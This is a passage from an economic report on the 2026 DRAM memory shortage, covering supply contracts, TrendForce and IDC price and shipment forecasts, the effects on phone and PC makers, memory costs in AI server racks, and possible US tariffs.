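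The agreements help much less when prices fall. Between $1.60 and 80 cents, the price of the covered half falls as fast as the market price. Samsung's reported limit of 5% a quarter would slow the fall more but still allow a drop of 19% in a year and 34% in two.

### Forecasts for late 2026 and 2027

TrendForce expects contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 to rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for all DRAM including HBM. Evertiq reports that price growth is slowing because of the price ceilings and because PC and phone makers have limited ability to pay more.

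Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reported the same forecast for conventional DRAM in early October, so the cuts in Chinese orders had not changed it. TrendForce did lower its fourth-quarter forecast for NAND, from 15–20% to 8–13%. This contrast is some of the best evidence that DRAM demand was still firm in the autumn, because similar customers cut orders for both products and only DRAM had enough other buyers.

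For 2027, TrendForce presented these forecasts for conventional DRAM in Seoul on 18 November, according to EconoTimes.

| Quarter of 2027 | Change from previous quarter |
| --- | --- |
| First | +5–10% |
| Second | +3–8% |
| Third | 0–5% |
| Fourth | 0–5% |

TrendForce's newer forecasts together imply a price increase of 8–31% over the year. They replace its earlier expectation that price rises would pick up again in the first quarter. Counterpoint expects smaller increases through the first quarter and stable prices from about the middle of the year.

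TrendForce has become more cautious. In May it expected upward pressure on prices to last through 2027. In July it still expected server DRAM prices to rise every quarter through the second half of 2027, though more slowly. By late November its base scenario had conventional DRAM prices flat in the second half of 2027 and falling from the first quarter of 2028. GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) points out that this timing depends on who buys the server memory that cloud companies give up. In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, prices start falling in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to DoNews' *DRAM需求不确定性上升，2027下半年价格或转跌* (2026), a machine-written brief.

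Prices look well supported for the first half of 2027. Little new supply will arrive by then, and buyers outside the agreements still pay more than those inside them. The second half is much less certain, because output will be growing while cloud companies may be using up their inventories.

### Did such contracts hold in earlier slumps?

Earlier DRAM agreements gave makers little protection because customers could reduce or postpone purchases with little penalty. In 2021 Micron said annual volume agreements covered more than three-quarters of its revenue, up from about a tenth five years before. Its revenue then halved, from $30.8 billion in the 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023. Micron's management now says its new contracts are "different from prior LTAs" (call transcript, MarketBeat, 2026), and their deposits and take-or-pay terms support that claim.

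The solar industry has tested contracts of this stronger kind. During the shortage of polysilicon before 2009, panel makers signed multiyear take-or-pay contracts for the material, which is used to make solar cells, and paid large sums in advance. The spot price then fell from more than $400 per kilogram in 2008 to less than $20 in 2012. Many customers renegotiated their contracts or left them. The German supplier Wacker kept advance payments from some of those that left. The American supplier Hemlock sued a subsidiary of the panel maker SolarWorld, and in 2016 a US court awarded Hemlock almost $800 million. By the time an appeals court upheld the award in 2017, SolarWorld was insolvent.

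The largest cloud companies are far richer than the solar firms were, so they are more likely to be able to pay. They are also hard for any memory maker to replace, so a maker might rather renegotiate with one than sue it. Deposits alone would not always keep a customer from leaving. Micron's original $22 billion in deposits was 22% of the minimum revenue it could enforce. A customer with an average deposit would therefore save money by leaving if the market price were more than 22% below the floor price, unless Micron could also collect the rest of what the customer owed in court.

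Unlike many polysilicon contracts, which had fixed prices, Micron's largest DRAM agreements follow the market price down to a floor, so customers would have little reason to leave unless the market fell below it. Samsung's customers could have reason to leave sooner. If market prices halved in a year while Samsung's contract prices fell by only 5% a quarter, its customers would end up paying 63% more than the market price.

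## How much more buyers can pay

Other buyers of memory, such as phone and PC makers, have less money than AI companies. When memory gets more expensive, a phone or PC maker can fit less of it, charge more for the device or accept a smaller profit. Some customers then keep their old device or buy nothing. Economists call these lost sales demand destruction, and it limits how far memory prices can rise even if AI demand holds.

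Suppose phones and PCs take a third of the world's DRAM. If their makers ship 20% fewer devices and put 10% less memory in each, they need only 72% as much DRAM (0.8 × 0.9). That frees about 9% of world supply, more than the 6.3% shortage that Gartner linked to a doubling of prices. Prices still rose in the third quarter of 2026, so other buyers, mainly of servers, must have taken what phone and PC makers gave up. As these makers cut back, the price depends more on cloud companies.

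Some customers are only waiting. They will probably return when devices get cheaper, and their purchases would then slow a fall in memory prices.

### What memory adds to the cost of a device

The table shows what the DRAM in three products would cost at the average price for the third quarter of 2026 and at the estimated average price a year earlier.

| | DRAM | At 45–50 cents per gigabit | At $1.90 per gigabit | Increase |
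| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone | 12 GB | $43–48 | $182 | $134–139 |
| Laptop | 16 GB | $58–64 | $243 | $179–186 |
| One CPU socket in an AI server | 1.5 TB | $5,400–6,000 | $22,800 | $16,800–17,400 |

Actual prices differ by product and by customer, and a buyer with a price ceiling might pay much less than one without.

Memory's share of the cost of a phone was already growing before the shortage. Counterpoint Research found that DRAM and storage made up more than 10% of the cost of parts in Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max in 2025, up from 8% in the equivalent 2020 model. In January 2026, Counterpoint put the share at 20% or more for top phones with 16–24 GB of DRAM and at least 512 GB of storage.

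Those shares are now out of date. If memory is $10 of every $100 spent on parts and its price quadruples, the same parts cost $130 and memory is 31% of the total. If memory starts at $20, it rises to half of the total. Apple probably pays less than this implies, because it secured supplies early.

Fitting less memory offsets only part of the increase. According to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*, IDC gave the example of a phone that had 12 GB of DRAM and 256 GB of storage a year ago and might now come with 8 GB and 128 GB for the same price. At the average prices above, the 8 GB of DRAM costs $122, compared with about $46 for the original 12 GB.

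### Fewer phones at higher prices

Phone and PC shipments each fell by about 20% in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechRadar. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that phone shipments fell 22.0% to 255.3 million, the steepest fall for any quarter on record.

IDC cut its forecast for the whole year three times before raising it slightly in December.

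| Date of IDC's forecast | Phone shipments, 2026 | Average phone price, 2026 | Phone shipments, 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 December 2025 | −0.9% | $465 | – |
| 26 February 2026 | −12.9% | $523 | +2% |
| 26 May 2026 | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
| 26 August 2026 | −16.7% | $581 | about −3% |
| 2 December 2026 | −14.0% | about $585 | −12.6% |

The first four forecasts for 2026 come from IDC's own publications. The first, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025), attributed the small decline partly to Apple moving its next basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027. The largest cut came later, in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), during the quarter when contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled.

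IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) attributes the decline to the US-Iran war as well as to memory, because the war raised oil and transport prices. The lowest forecast is in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, where Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) expected shipments to fall 27.2% in the second half of the year.

IDC's December forecast, which Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, added about 34 million phones to 2026 but cut 72 million from 2027. IDC had noted in October that some makers were raising production because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. Its figures include phones that makers have shipped but shops have yet to sell, so part of the 2026 increase may be phones made early rather than evidence that buyers can pay more than IDC thought in August.

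Counterpoint expects a smaller drop in phone shipments than IDC does. For every 100 phones shipped in 2025, Counterpoint expects about 81 in 2027 and 86 in 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). IDC's forecasts imply about 75 and 77.

IDC forecasts that the average phone will cost $682 in 2027, after increases of 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027. The average exaggerates how much the price of any one model rises, because it also goes up when fewer cheap phones are sold. If a market sells 50 phones at $150 and 50 at $750, the average is $450. If sales of the cheaper phone halve, the average rises to $550, although neither price has changed. IDC also expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10–30% in 2027.

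Phone buyers as a group are still spending more. IDC's figures imply that phone revenue was about $578 billion in 2025, and it forecasts $650 billion for 2027, an increase of $72 billion. Assuming that the average phone has 8 GB of DRAM and that makers pay the market average price, the industry's DRAM bill would rise by $77 billion, from about $39 billion in 2025 to $116 billion in 2027 at third-quarter 2026 prices. This suggests that the increase in DRAM spending alone could use up all the extra revenue, before makers pay more for storage. If memory prices rose sharply again, makers would have to accept lower profits, put less memory in phones or sell even fewer of them.

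### Cheap phones and poorer countries

IDC expects makers to ship about 180 million phones priced below $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Its previous forecast for 2027 was 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). Phones in this price range would fall from 42% of the market to 19%.

Shipments of phones above $200 would rise over the same two years, from about 737 million to 773 million, so shipments of cheaper phones would fall by more than the total. Some of those cheaper phones will still be sold, but they will count in the higher group because their prices have passed $200. For example, a buyer has to pay $40 more for a phone that used to cost $180 and now costs $220.

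The shortage hits the cheapest phones hardest. Makers shipped just over 170 million phones priced below $100 in 2025, and Popal and colleagues report that shipments in this group fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026. The DRAM for a phone with 4 GB cost about $15 in the third quarter of 2025 and would cost $61 at the average price a year later. That leaves $39 of a $100 price for the screen, battery, processor, storage, assembly, shipping and the retailer's share.

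IDC has called phones below $100 "permanently uneconomical". Whether that proves true depends on how far memory prices fall. Jeff Pu considers $8 per gigabyte most likely for 2028. At that price, 4 GB would still cost $32, and IDC would probably be right. In Pu's worst case for memory makers, the price would fall to $4 per gigabyte. 4 GB would then cost $16 again, and such phones could return.

Countries where people buy many cheap phones lose the most. In May, IDC forecast these changes in shipments for 2026:

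| Region | Change in phone shipments, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Middle East and Africa | −23% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | −19% |
| Asia-Pacific without Japan and China | −14% |
| China | −13% |
| North America | −6.3% |

In North America, 60% of the phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800, so the same increase in memory costs is a much smaller share of the price. Customers there can also pay in installments, often without interest. By August, IDC expected shipments to emerging markets as a whole to fall by more than 20%.

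The same difference appears between brands. IDC expects shipments of Android phones to fall 21.4% in 2026 and 15.8% in 2027, while it expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027. Apple sells few cheap phones, whereas Chinese brands such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo sell many. IDC says these brands have to choose between protecting their margins and keeping their sales.

### PCs

IDC also cut its forecast for PCs. Tarre's *IDC cuts 2026 PC forecast as memory shortages bite* (2026) reports that late in 2025 IDC expected shipments to fall 2.4% in 2026, and by March it expected them to fall 11.3%. The second figure came from a February forecast, in which IDC (2026) expected the PC market to level off in 2027. It now expects shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to 227 million machines. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that PC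 makers, like phone makers, are dropping their cheapest models, and that IDC expects PC shipments to recover by only 4% in 2028.

PC prices should rise 15.7% in 2027, which would more than make up for the fall in shipments and lift revenue by almost 3%. Companies that need computers for their staff will often pay the higher prices. A household with a working laptop can wait. IDC advised people who can't wait to buy during the 2026 holiday season, when some shops still had laptops with 16 GB of memory for less than $500. At the third-quarter average price, the DRAM alone would cost about half that, so these laptops probably contain memory that their makers bought earlier or under an agreement.

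### The loss in Samsung's phone business

Samsung gains more from expensive memory than any other company, yet its mobile and network division has been losing money. Money Today (2026) attributes the division's first quarterly loss, in the second quarter of 2026, to the sharp rise in memory prices. The division lost 0.6 trillion won in the third quarter, according to *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (박, 2026). A year earlier it had made a profit of 3.6 trillion won. Samsung publishes profit only for phones and network equipment together, although 凤凰网's *三星三季度净利增逾5倍，手机业务亏损4亿美元* (2026) assigns the loss to phones alone.

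Samsung made this loss even though its phone revenue rose 11% over the year to 37.3 trillion won, helped by new folding phones and a higher average price. The loss was slightly smaller than in the second quarter. Samsung had a well-known brand, many expensive models and its own memory business, but it still could not pass on all of its higher costs. Smaller brands that sell mainly cheap phones are in a weaker position.

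The loss exaggerates the harm to Samsung as a whole, because the chip division receives what the phone division pays it for memory. But the phone division has reason to look for other suppliers. Liang (2026), in *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*, mentions reports that both Samsung and Apple were considering memory from Chinese suppliers.

On its October earnings call, Samsung said it would concentrate on its most expensive phones in 2027 and steer buyers of cheaper ones towards the middle of its range. It expects the market to keep selling fewer phones for more money.

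### What AI builders can pay

Memory is also a large part of the cost of AI equipment. TrendForce forecast that memory would make up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and Vivek Arya of Bank of America forecast that it would make up 35% of spending on AI infrastructure.

A rough calculation for one Vera Rubin rack gives a similar answer to Arya's. The rack's 54 terabytes of conventional DRAM would cost about $821,000 at $1.90 per gigabit. Its 72 GPUs carry 288 GB of HBM4 each, or about 166,000 gigabits, which would cost $332,000 at $2 per gigabit and $664,000 at the $4 Hwang expects. The rest of the rack is harder to price. The bank HSBC estimated in 2024 that an earlier 72-GPU rack would sell for about $3 million, of which perhaps $2.7 million was for everything except memory. If that part still costs the same, memory makes up 30–35% of the new rack's cost.

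TrendForce's share is probably higher because it covers all the equipment cloud companies buy. General-purpose servers have no expensive GPUs, so memory is a larger part of their cost, and storage systems consist mostly of NAND.

Expensive memory would slow data centre construction if cloud companies had fixed budgets. The rack would have cost about $3.2 million at the average DRAM price of a year earlier and with HBM at $2.

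| | Cost of one rack | Racks for $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DRAM at the average price of a year earlier, HBM at $2 | $3.24 million | 309 |
| DRAM at $1.90, HBM at $2 | $3.85 million | 260 |
| DRAM at $1.90, HBM at $4 | $4.19 million | 239 |

The higher DRAM price would therefore mean 16% fewer racks for the same money, and more expensive HBM would raise that to 23%. So far, cloud companies have raised their budgets instead. TrendForce forecasts that the largest will roughly double their spending in 2026, which would buy more racks despite the higher price. TechSpot reports that some are buying chips before they have the electricity to run them. For those companies, power limits the number of working servers more than memory prices do.

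The effect on the price of AI services should be modest. The rise in the DRAM price adds about $616,000 to the cost of a rack, or $8,550 for each GPU. If the rack runs day and night for five years, that comes to about 20 cents an hour for each GPU, and HBM at $4 would add another 10 cents. In 2025 customers typically paid $2–3 an hour to rent an H100, a GPU two generations older. An operator could recover the extra cost by raising prices by about a tenth, or less on a newer GPU that rents for more. If the rack ran only half the time, the extra cost per hour of use would double.

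Relative to the product's cost, the increase is somewhat smaller for AI builders than for phone makers. It adds 19% to the cost of the rack. For a phone with 8 GB of DRAM, it adds about $91, which is 20% of the average selling price in 2025 and a larger share of the phone's production cost. AI companies can outbid phone makers because they expect the rack to earn the money back, and because a missing module can leave far more expensive equipment idle. Phone buyers have to pay out of income and usually own a phone that still works.

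If the DRAM price doubled again, the rack would cost $821,000 more and each GPU hour 26 cents more. A cloud company whose GPUs are fully rented could probably absorb that, but one that borrows to build or rents out its GPUs at a thin margin might not be able to. How much AI builders can pay depends on AI revenue and on lenders, and it could fall quickly if revenue disappointed or lenders pulled back. Phone and PC buyers couldn't make up for the lost demand at anything near the current price.

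### Who should get scarce memory

In late October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that it was "quite terrible" for people to have so much of the world's limited DRAM in their own computers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO says it's 'quite terrible' for your PC to have RAM* reports that the conversation was about running AI models at home instead of in a data centre. Altman argued that memory in the cloud is in use more of the time.

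Elon Musk, whose AI company also buys memory for data centres, mocked the remark in a reply that gave Moore (2026) its title, *'The people deserve to have their RAM too!'* After the backlash, Altman said his comments had been taken out of context and wrote on X, "I want you to have so much RAM", according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals on controversial RAM comments*. Two days after the podcast came out, Altman met about 50 Samsung executives in Yongin, but neither OpenAI nor Samsung has announced a memory supply deal.

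Altman's technical point is sound for AI models. If 1,000 people each ran a model with 70 gigabytes of weights at home, they would need 70 terabytes of memory for the weights alone. If only 50 of them used it at any moment, a data centre could serve them with five copies of the weights and 50 caches of 33 gigabytes each, or 2 terabytes in total.

But few people bought their memory to run such a model. An ordinary laptop needs its 16 GB for the operating system, a browser and documents, even when the AI runs elsewhere. Moving AI into the cloud saves only the extra memory that enthusiasts would buy for it, which is a small part of what PCs use. People may also prefer to run a model at home for reasons other than efficiency, such as privacy or working offline.

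Who gets the memory depends on contracts and prices. IDC estimates that AI customers have reserved about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity through supply agreements and orders. It expects makers to send most of their new output to AI and servers first, because margins are higher there. The shortage for phones and PCs would then ease only in the second half of 2028.

The usual defence of this system is that memory goes to whoever can earn the most from it, and that high prices pay for new factories. The objection is that a bid also depends on how much money the bidder has. A person who can't afford a $150 phone may value it more than a cloud company values the 4 GB of memory inside, and may have no other way to get online. Cheap phones would need only a small share of the memory supply. Putting 4 GB in each of the 171 million phones sold for less than $100 in 2025 would take about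 5.5 billion gigabits, or 1.3% of a year's DRAM output at the current rate. About 12,700 Vera Rubin racks would use the same amount.

Memory makers could therefore supply the cheapest phones without much effect on AI, but someone would have to cover the price difference. The gap between $1.90 and 45–50 cents per gigabit comes to about $8 billion a year.

### US tariffs

In January 2026 the US government put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI processors and exempted those meant for American data centres. The tariff did not cover ordinary memory. Two days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened memory makers with a 100% tariff unless they built factories in the United States. The threat had no date at that point, but the government had also said it might extend its chip tariffs more widely.

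A tariff on memory would cost American buyers more in a shortage than in a glut. A foreign maker may absorb part of the tariff to keep its customers when memory is plentiful, but in a shortage it can sell the same chips in another country at the full price. If buyers paid the whole tariff, a 25% rate would add $61 to the price of the DRAM in a 16 GB laptop and $5,700 to the price of the DRAM in a Vera Rubin CPU socket. A 100% tariff would add four times as much.

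The effect of a tariff would depend largely on what it covered. Most of the memory in American phones and laptops arrives inside finished devices, so a tariff on separate chips and modules would mainly affect companies that assemble machines in the United States, including some server makers. Micron could avoid the tariff on memory made in Virginia and, from mid-2027, in Idaho, but it makes most of its DRAM in Asia. For the next few years, a broad tariff would raise American prices without bringing any factory into production sooner.
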